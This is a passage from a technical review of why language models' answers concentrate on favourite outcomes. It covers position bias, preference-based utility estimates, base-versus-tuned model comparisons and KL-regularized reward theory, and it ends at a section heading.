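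They asked each question in both orders and kept the pairs in which the model seemed to claim a random choice both times. A model choosing at random would pick the same person in both orders 50% of the time. A model that always preferred James would do so 100% of the time, and one that always chose option A would do so 0% of the time.

None of the 50 combinations of model and test came within five points of 50%. In 45 of them, the models picked the same option in both orders more than 55% of the time. The other five were below 45%, which indicates a preference for a position. If a model chooses one option with probability $p$ regardless of order, its choices agree with probability

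$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 70% therefore corresponds to choosing the preferred option about 82% of the time. But the preferred option could be a man in one question and a woman in the next, so agreement alone does not show a bias towards men or women.

Marcuzzi and colleagues identified the claims by searching for keywords, which they acknowledge is unreliable. They therefore ran another test in which they prompted the models to answer randomly. The table shows the gap between the two options' shares of the answers in two of their gender tests, where a gap of 0.8 means a 90/10 split. In RedditBias the models choose between a stereotypical sentence and its opposite, and in the toxicity test they choose whether a man or a woman is more likely to have made a toxic statement.

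| Model | RedditBias, usual prompt | RedditBias, told to be random | Toxicity, usual prompt | Toxicity, told to be random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 17B-16E | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.22 |

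Marcuzzi and colleagues describe most models as "anything but" random under this instruction. That fits the Llama models, but the gap for GPT-OSS-120B and the newer Qwen models shrank a lot. Even a gap of zero doesn't prove that a model chose randomly. A model that always answered A would have the same gap, because each option is A in half of the prompts.

The same study also tested 54 versions of the prompt that rephrased its parts or changed their order. Asking the models to reason step by step made the gap vary less across these versions, but also made it larger. On RedditBias, GPT-OSS-120B's gap was 0.77 with reasoning and close to zero without it, but the prompt without reasoning also ended with "My answer would be:", so reasoning was not the only difference between the two prompts.

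Forcing a choice can also hide a model's tendency to decline to answer. When Marcuzzi and colleagues added "Prefer not to answer" to questions about which group should receive an advantage, the models chose it in 38% to 98% of replies. On pairs of sentences from another stereotype test, they chose it at most 20% of the time. So a forced answer may reflect a firm preference on some questions but little more than the need to answer on others.

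### Utilities inferred from forced choices

This ambiguity matters most when researchers use forced choices to infer what a model values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to compare pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The models had to answer the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" with only "A" or "B".

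They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers that measure how much a model values each outcome, that would best explain the choices. In their model, the utility of outcome $x$ varies around an average $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ depends on how large the gap between the two averages is compared with this variation:

$$\Pr(x \text{ chosen over } y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

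Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the choices fit this formula well, the preferences are coherent in the sense that a single ranking explains most of them. Larger models' choices fitted the formula better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

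A model may also choose an outcome because it is option A. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked each question in both orders, usually ten times each, and pooled the answers. A model that always chose A would then choose each outcome 50% of the time, and the formula would give the two outcomes equal utility.

The objection is that a real preference can disappear in the same way. Suppose a model's preference for $x$ has log odds of $d$, and being option A adds $b$ to the log odds of whichever outcome appears there. The average probability of choosing $x$ is then

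$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d+b)}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-b)}}\right)$$

With $d = 1$ and no position bias, the model chooses $x$ 73% of the time. With a position bias of $b = 4$, it chooses $x$ 99.3% of the time when $x is option A and 4.7% when $x$ is option B. The average is 52%, which we can't distinguish from indifference with twenty answers.

Averaging the log odds, as PriDe does for exam questions, would recover the preference, since $(5 + (-3))/2 = 1$. But this method requires the model's token probabilities. If an answer has a true probability of 99.3%, ten sampled answers will usually all be the same, which makes the estimated log odds infinite.

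They argue that position bias is how a model expresses indifference when it must choose. A person with no preference might also always pick the first option, and averaging the two orders correctly records a tie. This is plausible, and the models' frequent choice of "Prefer not to answer" when that option is available gives it some support. Position bias alone could not produce the coherent rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found, since always choosing A gives every outcome the same utility.

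It could still distort the distances between outcomes, especially if its strength varies from one pair to another. The study's most striking results, its "exchange rates" between lives, depend on these distances. Mazeika and colleagues infer that GPT-4o would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They model utility as rising with the logarithm of the number of lives, so an error in a utility gap has a large effect on the exchange rate. If the true gap were half as large, the rate would be $\sqrt{10}$, or about three to one.

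One way to test the defence is to improve one option slightly. If a model is indifferent between two outcomes and picks A only to break the tie, improving B should make it switch. If it keeps choosing A when B is clearly better, its position bias is overriding a preference.

*Fragile Preferences* (2025) also distinguishes tie-breaking from distorted judgement, in tests on résumés and colours. Models favoured the first option when all the options were of high quality and later options when quality was lower. Always picking the first option in a tie would not produce this reversal, but a more complicated habit might, such as taking the first good candidate and looking further when the early ones are weak. Whether the cause is tie-breaking or distorted judgement, the order of the résumés helps decide which applicant is chosen.

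Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether incidental wording changed the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the question, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long passages about software. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated.

This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but weaker evidence that close comparisons are. The outcomes range from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and a correlation over such a wide range can stay high even if many neighbouring outcomes swap places. The utilities also combine both orders of the options, so a strong position bias could cancel out before they are compared.

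These checks also cannot show how a model interprets the question. One prompt pairs saving a child from a terminal illness with saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion, but does not specify that choosing one means losing the other. A model could interpret the prompt as asking which outcome would be more welcome news, or which one to save. Rewordings that keep this ambiguity can give nearly identical utilities under either interpretation.

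## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

Most of the favourites described so far came from assistants. Researchers test whether post-training produced them by running the same prompt on a model before and after post-training and comparing the outcome distributions. Ansari did this with 15 pairs of models.

Comparing a base model with an assistant isolates the effect of post-training only if the assistant was trained from that base model and both get the same prompt. Using the same prompt is difficult because a base model continues text and may not treat an instruction as a request. Researchers often reword the prompt for the base model or add solved examples, so the change in prompt could cause a difference in the answers.

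### The number 97

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022), a post by a pseudonymous researcher, is an early comparison of two OpenAI models. Janus asked each for a random integer between 0 and 100 and began the reply with "Ok, the integer is". The base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bias towards 42. Text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, strongly favoured 97. With other prompts its top answer was often 33 or 42, usually with a probability between 10% and 70%. But when the prompt imitated a Python session, its distribution was flatter than davinci's.

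Longer replies also tended to end the same way. When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 wrote that there was no one answer and ended by saying it was up to the individual to decide. janus then changed words partway through the reply and had the model continue from there at temperature 0. Most edits produced nearly the same ending, and one produced exactly the same ending. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the replies became nonsense before they departed from the usual pattern.

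In the post's original title, janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for replies that people prefer. janus later added a correction because OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on answers written by people and on model-written answers that human raters had given top marks.

A follow-up test included text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, and its answers did not concentrate on 97. Across four random-number prompts, the base model's answers were not consistently more spread out than those of the two tuned models. The test therefore gave no reason to think RLHF in particular was the cause. It did not rule RLHF out either, because text-davinci-002 was trained on highly rated answers that came mostly from earlier tuned models, some of which may have been trained with RLHF.

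Readers of the follow-up also noticed that text-davinci-002 descended from a different base model, code-davinci-002, so some of its differences from davinci could have existed before any post-training. At least one of the repeated endings was not specific to the tuned model. In a story about a chatbot's lawyer, text-davinci-002 repeatedly had the lawyer leave at the end, but davinci did the same in six of ten attempts at temperature 0.3.

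### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) avoided the problem of mismatched base models by using a single one, Llama 3.1, and four assistants built on it. One assistant was Meta's own Instruct version, and the other three came from a separate project called Tulu. Tulu-SFT had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. Tulu-DPO added direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies, and Tulu-Full added reinforcement learning. All the models came in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

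West and Potts collected 1,500 integers from 0 to 10 from each model, in independent calls. The base models' answers were fairly even, though 7 was already the most common. All the assistants chose 7 much more often, and Meta's version chose it most of the time. On a chi-square measure, the assistants' answers were about ten or more times as far from uniform as the base model's. Post-training seems to have strengthened an existing preference here. janus had found little relation between the favourites of davinci and text-davinci-002, but text-davinci-002 was not derived from davinci.

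Temperature alone did not explain the difference. West and Potts raised the temperature of the 8-billion-parameter assistants until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The assistants' numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the added randomness produced replies that were not valid numbers.

When writing ten integers in a row, the larger Tulu models spread them more evenly than their base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats. A fair generator would produce ten different integers only about once in 650 sequences, and would most often produce three repeats. The base models also most often produced three repeats, while every assistant most often produced none.

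West and Potts also had the models play games in which a predictable player loses. In rock paper scissors, the opponent read the model's probabilities for its next move and played whatever beat the most likely one. In hide and seek, it searched the most likely hiding place. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
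|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71 |
| Base | −15 | 51 |
| Tulu-SFT | −21 | 6 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tulu-Full | −34 | −34 |
| Llama Instruct | −50 | −38 |

The base model was also exploitable, but less than any assistant. Fine-tuning on example answers made play more predictable, and preference training made it even more predictable. Reinforcement learning added little predictability at this size. In rock paper scissors, the assistants also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

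In the much smaller creative test, people compared four-line poems by the base model, Llama Instruct and Tulu-Full on four topics, with five poems per model on each topic. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, which would happen one time in 81 if the three models were equally likely to win. It never wrote the poem judged most pleasant. Its poems had the lowest median rank for overall preference, although one of them came first. Counting only the top poem on each topic favours a model whose quality varies widely over one that is consistently decent.

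The prompts differed slightly, since the assistants got their usual chat format, sometimes with the opening words of a reply supplied, while the base model got plain text and occasionally different wording. West and Potts also report that models with better scores on standard benchmarks did worse on these tasks, and suggest a trade-off. But all ten models belong to one family, so this correlation may mostly reflect the difference between base models and assistants.

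### Following the training stage by stage

Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. They asked each model 200 times for a single answer drawn from each of five target distributions: an even spread over five options, a fair coin, a 70/30 split and two uneven spreads over five options. The average total variation distance (TV) from the targets was higher in the tuned versions, rising from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. Mistral's developer describes its tuning as supervised, with no RLHF stage, so the increase can occur without RLHF.

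A perfect sampler would average about 0.04 because of random variation, and a model that always gave the most likely option would average 0.54. Qwen2.5's instruction-tuned version scored the same as the second model on each of the five targets, so it had collapsed completely to the most likely option. All three base models missed both of the uneven five-option targets by 0.30 or more. But tuning reduced Llama's error on the 70/30 split from 0.15 to 0.02.

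To find which stage of training introduces the error, Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy) after every stage. They also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which has the same base as the Qwen2.5 assistant but was trained further on trillions of tokens of code and other text instead of being instruction-tuned.

| Model | Average TV from the targets |
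|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 0.236 |
| OLMo-2 after SFT | 0.321 |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | 0.411 |
| OLMo-2 after reinforcement learning | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5 base | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 0.540 |

The error grew at every stage of OLMo-2's post-training, and SFT and DPO contributed about equally. The last increase, 0.031, could be chance, since Mistral's base model scored 0.20 in one run and 0.16 in another. However, the stages came in the same order in a second run of the OLMo-2 test. Each stage started from the result of the one before, so the figures don't show what DPO or reinforcement learning would do if applied directly to a base model.

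The Qwen2.5-Coder result is good evidence that more training does not by itself cause the collapse. Qwen2.5-Coder's advantage over the base model is too small to show that training on code improves sampling.

### Changing the weights and keeping the prompt

In these comparisons, the base models' prompts included three solved examples before each request, while the tuned models' prompts contained only the request, in their chat format. Jang and colleagues therefore ran another experiment using the three-example prompt for every model, so that only the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) differed.

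They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's and added a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference back to the base:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model and $\alpha = 1$ gives the tuned model. Setting $\alpha = 1.25$ moves the weights in the same direction as tuning did, but a quarter further. The table shows the average total variation distance from the targets.

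| Change in weights | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to Instruct | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The error rose with each increase in $\alpha$, except at the first step for OLMo-2. The answers also became more concentrated. Over the full range of $\alpha$, the average probability of the top answer rose from 0.40 to 0.55 for OLMo-2 and from 0.59 to 0.95 for Qwen2.5.

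This is the strongest evidence in the study that tuning causes the concentration. The prompt also mattered for Qwen2.5 Instruct, which scored 0.540 in its chat format and 0.459 with the base model's prompt, so the difference in prompts accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap first reported. OLMo-2 after SFT scored almost the same with both prompts. The experiment does not isolate which part of the tuning data or procedure is responsible, because it compares weights that differ in everything tuning changed.

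Post-training did not damage the models' ability to write a balanced list. On the same five targets, lists of 20 answers from Llama 3.1 had an average TV of 0.08 before instruction tuning and 0.06 after.

All of these checkpoints are small. The developers of the larger commercial assistants don't release the matching base models, so outside researchers can't run the comparison on those assistants.

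### The role of the training data

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three lines of post-training from a single base model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They collected 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics and stories, and measured how much the replies differed in meaning by comparing their embeddings.

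The Think line was first trained on 2.3 million worked answers from two other models. The Instruct line started from the resulting model and was then trained on 2.2 million examples from more varied sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models had only reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

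| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Almost all of the Think line's loss of variety came at the first stage, while the Instruct line also lost a good deal during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine where the loss occurs. The Instruct line had two rounds of supervised training on example answers, and the second restored some of the variety that the first had removed, so supervised training does not always narrow a model. But the effect of retraining a narrowed model can't be separated here from the effect of more varied data.

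RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because these models had changed little in other ways. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. On the same problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct line. How much reinforcement learning reduces variety evidently depends on the starting model and how far the training goes.

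Post-training reduces variety partly by removing wrong answers, which can differ in many ways. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement using only correct replies. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss of variety remained, so the correct replies had also become more alike. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% remained.

Post-training also reduced variety in stories, which have no correct answer. The 16 stories written for each prompt were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones before post-training and 2.6 after it. But a language model acting as judge preferred the post-trained model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. People who read a single story would probably agree with the judge, but anyone who read all 16 would notice the repetition.

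Turning off the Think models' written reasoning lowered accuracy by 8 to 32 percentage points on tasks with checkable answers, but the final answers stayed about as similar to each other as before.

### Sensitivity to wording

The evidence on concentration mostly agrees, but studies disagree about whether post-training makes a model more sensitive to incidental wording.

*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on factual questions. The researchers collected 12 answers per question, divided equally among two to six paraphrases, and calculated what share of the variation in meaning was between paraphrases rather than between repeated answers to the same paraphrase. With two paraphrases, the share was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model on one set of questions, and 26% and 32% on another. The chat model had a higher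 share in all eight comparisons, and Cox and colleagues conclude that it is more sensitive to wording than the base model.

Wording's share of the variance can also rise because the other variation shrinks. Suppose wording contributes 2 units of variance and repeated sampling contributes 8, so wording's share is 20%. If post-training halves the sampling variance and doesn't change the effect of wording, the share rises to 33%. Cox and colleagues also add a small constant to the formula to avoid dividing by zero, and this gives a score of 50% to any question with 12 identical answers. A chat model that gives the same answer whatever the wording could therefore look more sensitive to wording than a base model. With six paraphrases, a model unaffected by wording should score 50% anyway, and the gap between the two models shrinks to about one point in that case. The results are weak evidence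 that the chat model responds more to wording.

*POSIX* (2024), which introduced an index of prompt sensitivity, also found that instruction-tuned models tended to be more sensitive than their base models for most types of rewording. The difference was largest for OLMo and smallest for Mistral. To separate the effects of the training stages, the study tuned Llama 2 and Mistral on example answers alone. These versions were usually more sensitive than the finished chat models, which suggests that the later stages may reverse some of the increase in sensitivity.

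*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) used the same index to test how sensitivity changes with the weight that training gives to predicting the prompt and the response. The conventional setting produced the least sensitive model in only one of 15 combinations of model and data, and it often produced a model more sensitive than the base model. Giving the response less weight consistently reduced sensitivity.

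However, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that almost all tuned models were less sensitive than their base models on ARC, a set of school science questions. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) argues that comparisons between released checkpoints don't show what a particular round of tuning did. It proposes measuring one model before and after tuning on a single task, with the same paraphrases each time, and varying the instruction used during tuning.

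Concentration could produce both results. Suppose a base model chooses an answer 55% of the time with one wording and 45% with another. If post-training multiplies every logit gap by ten, the shares become 88% and 12%, and the difference grows from 10 points to 76. If the base model's shares were 80% and 70%, the same change would raise both above 99.9% and the difference would almost disappear. Post-training would then reduce sensitivity to wording on questions where every wording favours the same answer, as is likely on an easy science exam, and increase it where the leading answers are nearly tied.

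janus's observations fit this account. Slight changes to the prompt usually left text-davinci-002's favourite number in place, but an entirely different prompt often gave it a new favourite, which it chose with similar confidence. davinci kept its slight preference for 42 with nearly all the prompts.

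## Theories of why outcomes concentrate

Post-training makes a model's answers more concentrated, but that doesn't explain why it happens or why the favourite number is 42 rather than 58. Proposed explanations point to the text a model learns from, the reward it receives, the tastes of the people who rate its answers, and the example answers it copies. More than one can be true, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where their predictions differ.

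### Frequencies in text

A base model learns how often people write each answer, so it should favour the same answers they do, including 7 and 37 when picking a random number. Wagner and Abend cite research by Gupta and colleagues that attributes the bias towards heads to "heads" being the more common outcome in the training text.

Text frequency can affect an answer even when only one answer is right. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, had OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 decode messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, though the decoding rule was the same. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that step-by-step reasoning helped more when the correct message was more probable. GPT-4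 was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic that decoding required.

Bayes' rule suggests why this influence should be strongest when a prompt asks for a random choice. The probability of answer $y$ given prompt $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is how common the answer is in general and $P(x \mid y)$ is how well the prompt fits it. Only one message fits a cipher, so a model that decodes perfectly can ignore how common that message is. When the prompt asks for a random number, every permitted answer fits equally well, so the answer depends only on $P(y)$.

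If this were the whole explanation, models trained on similar text would share the same mild biases. Base models come fairly close to that, but assistants don't. Jang and colleagues asked six models for a number from 1 to 100 and found five different favourites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 every time, a much stronger preference than people are likely to have.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found a similar gap when they asked models to name a US state. The models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. But when Claude 4 Sonnet was asked to list states with their probabilities, the averages over ten lists closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The model had evidently roughly retained the text frequencies, so something else made its single answers more concentrated.

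The effects of training text and post-training are also becoming harder to separate. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short online essay, points out that ChatGPT's writing is now common on the web, and that developers use ChatGPT to write and rate training examples for competing models. A new model can therefore pick up an assistant's favoured answers by imitation. This would explain how those answers spread between models, but not how the first assistant came to favour them.

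### Rewards for single answers

Text prediction rewards a model for matching frequencies, but reward training does not. If heads earns a reward of $r_h$, tails earns $r_t$, and the model answers heads with probability $p$, its average reward is

$$p\,r_h + (1-p)\,r_t$$

The expected reward is linear in $p$, the probability of answering heads, so a 50/50 split is never the only best policy. If heads earns even slightly more than tails, the best policy is to answer heads every time. If the rewards are equal, every value of $p$ earns the same, so a model that always answers heads does as well as one that splits its answers evenly.

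The problem remains even if the raters want a fair coin, because each of them judges a single reply. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, argued in reply to janus's findings that the reward depends on one prompt and one reply, while people's real preferences depend on the whole distribution of replies, because many copies of the model are answering at once. He thought that reward training could still reach a sensible random strategy in the limit, but might need orders of magnitude more ratings.

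People's ratings also differ from their behaviour. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) used human-written answers from online forums, which rules out training on model-written text as the cause. Counting every answer equally gives the distribution of what people write, and weighting answers by readers' preferences shifts it towards what people like to read. Models trained with equal and preference-based weighting differed in the same way.

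### The effect of the penalty

The penalty that developers add changes this result. It measures the distance from a reference distribution, which may come from a base model or from one already tuned on examples. For a given prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the reference probability of answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the new probability and $R(y)$ the reward. Training then tries to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

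The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the solution step by step. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a term with a multiplier $\lambda$ enforces that. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

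$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$, and collecting everything that is the same for all answers into a constant $Z$, gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The best new probability is therefore proportional to the old one times $e^{R(y)/\beta}$. According to *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), any other distribution $\pi$ falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only solution.

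For two answers $a$ and $b$, the constant cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose the reward for $a$ is 0.5 higher than for $b$, and $\beta$ is 0.1. This gap multiplies the odds in favour of $a$ by $e^5$, or about 148. If the two answers started equally likely, $a$ ends with a probability of 99.3%. If $b$ started ten times as likely as $a$, $a$ still ends almost 15 times as likely as $b$. With $\beta = 1$, the same gap multiplies the odds by only 1.65, and two answers that started equally likely end at 62% and 38%.

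This can produce a favourite even if nobody prefers 42 to 58. Developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's ratings, and it is unlikely to give a hundred equally good numbers exactly the same score. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a meaningless gap of 0.1 between two numbers' scores would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by $e$, or about 2.7. Such gaps would explain why favourites differ between developers and why an assistant can have favourites that its base model did not. But the explanation is suspiciously flexible, because some pattern of accidental scores could produce any favourite. A proper test would be to read the reward model's score for each number from 1 to 100 and check whether the formula predicts the assistant's answers.

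The reward can be only part of the cause, because supervised training on example answers, which uses no reward, had already concentrated the outcomes of OLMo-2 and Mistral.

### Must penalised training collapse?

Recent papers start from the same formula and reach seemingly opposite conclusions. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents mode collapse. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too, because $e^{R/\beta}$ is never zero.

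GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the policy that maximises the objective is often a collapsed one. They point out that the odds between two answers grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. With a penalty of 0.001, which they give as an example of a weak one, a reward gap of 0.005 multiplies the odds by 148, and a gap of 0.01 by about 22,000.

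"Collapse" has a different meaning in each paper. An answer with a 1 in 22,000 chance meets the first paper's requirement of a probability above zero, but a user will almost certainly never see it. The second paper's meaning is the relevant one for outcome distributions.

GX-Chen and colleagues also consider answers with equal rewards, which are common when a program marks each answer right or wrong. Under the formula, the odds between such answers stay at their reference values, however weak the penalty is. If a model finds one correct solution 50 times as often as another before training, it should still do so afterwards. In theory, giving every number the same reward would leave 42's share unchanged.

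Ties may be less stable in practice, because training works from a limited number of sampled answers. The process can resemble repeatedly drawing a ball from an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball, and returning it each time with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at a value anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the early draws. Training methods that reward an answer only for beating the average reduce this effect, though some random drift remains. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post, also attributes the problem partly to the training rule. It proposes a rule that limits the total reinforcement an action can receive, however often the model tries it.

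*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this concentration to the goal of maximising average reward. Under idealised training without a penalty, the log odds between two outcomes keep changing in proportion to the difference in their rewards, so even a tiny difference eventually makes one outcome dominate. A penalty counteracts this, but developers have to tune its strength, $\beta$, to prevent collapse. They may have little reason to do so if they choose $\beta$ by having people rate one reply per prompt, because a setting that makes every reply the same can score very well.

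Collapse is still not a mathematical necessity. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting* gives a reward for which penalised training reaches a chosen target distribution $p(y)$ exactly:

$$R(y) = \beta \log\frac{p(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Substituting this into the formula cancels $\pi_0(y)$ and leaves $p(y)$. For example, if 42 starts at 3% and should be at 1%, and $\beta$ is 0.1, its reward must be −0.11 and the reward for each of the other numbers must be about 0.002. These rewards depend on how often the model already gives each answer, which a person rating a single reply cannot know.

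### A taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a reason why rewards would favour answers that are already common. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this taste, which the paper calls typicality bias, the reward contains a bonus for being likely under the base model:

$$R(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$$

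Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (The paper's version also has a noise term that cancels out.) Putting this reward into the penalised optimum, with the base model as the reference, gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When many answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training only raises the base probabilities to the power $\gamma$. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ larger than 1, which favours the answers that were already more likely.

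Suppose a base model picks 42 with a probability of 3% and each of the other 99 integers with a probability of 0.98%, so 42 is about 3.06 times as likely as any other integer. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is 5, and the ratio becomes $3.06^5$, or about 269. The probability of 42 rises to $269/(269+99)$, or 73%, so a barely noticeable preference becomes about as strong as GPT-4o's.

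Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a collection of replies rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the reply that was more likely under a base model also got the higher helpfulness rating. It tended to, and they estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. With the first model, a one-standard-deviation advantage in likelihood raised the odds of getting the higher rating by 42%.

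They also examined 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The preferred reply was more likely under the base model in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. This is weaker evidence because the test did not hold quality constant. One of the datasets also contains GPT-4's judgements rather than people's.

The HelpSteer estimates are good evidence that raters favour likely text, but they do not necessarily show that familiarity is the reason. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity, and clear writing is probably also more predictable. Part of $\alpha$ could therefore reflect raters' preference for quality rather than familiarity.

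The estimates also can't be put directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured likelihood as an average per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. For a 100-token reply, the average is the total divided by 100, so a coefficient of 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the total. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ would then be about 1.06 instead of 6.7, which is hardly any sharpening. A one-token answer such as "42" doesn't need this conversion, but nobody knows whether the coefficient from long replies applies to single numbers. The theory therefore correctly predicts that sharpening occurs, but doesn't yet predict how much.

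The bias may also enter through the reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models are sensitive to the writing styles of particular model families, so training can favour familiar phrasing over quality. A model whose style the reward model favours may receive inflated rewards whatever it writes.

If training makes a model give the most typical reply to each prompt, the most typical reply to a request for five jokes is a list of five different jokes. The model can then repeat the same list in every call, even though the jokes in it differ from one another. This fits the nearly identical but well-balanced lists that Jang and colleagues obtained from GPT-4o.

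But sharpening alone cannot change which answer is most likely. If 42 is more likely than 97 before training, it remains more likely after both probabilities are raised to the same positive power. A change of favourite requires a difference in $r_{\text{true}}$ or some other cause, and typicality bias makes the change harder. Suppose 42 starts three times as likely as 97, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Without typicality bias, the two become equally likely if $r_{\text{true}}$ is 0.11 higher for 97. With $\gamma = 5$, sharpening raises the ratio from 3 to $3^5$, or 243, and $r_{\text{true}}$ must be 0.55 higher for 97.

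The theory therefore fits the Llama 3.1 assistants, which prefer 7 more strongly than their base model does. It is harder to tell whether the theory explains text-davinci-002's choice of 97, because davinci was not its base model.

### One written answer

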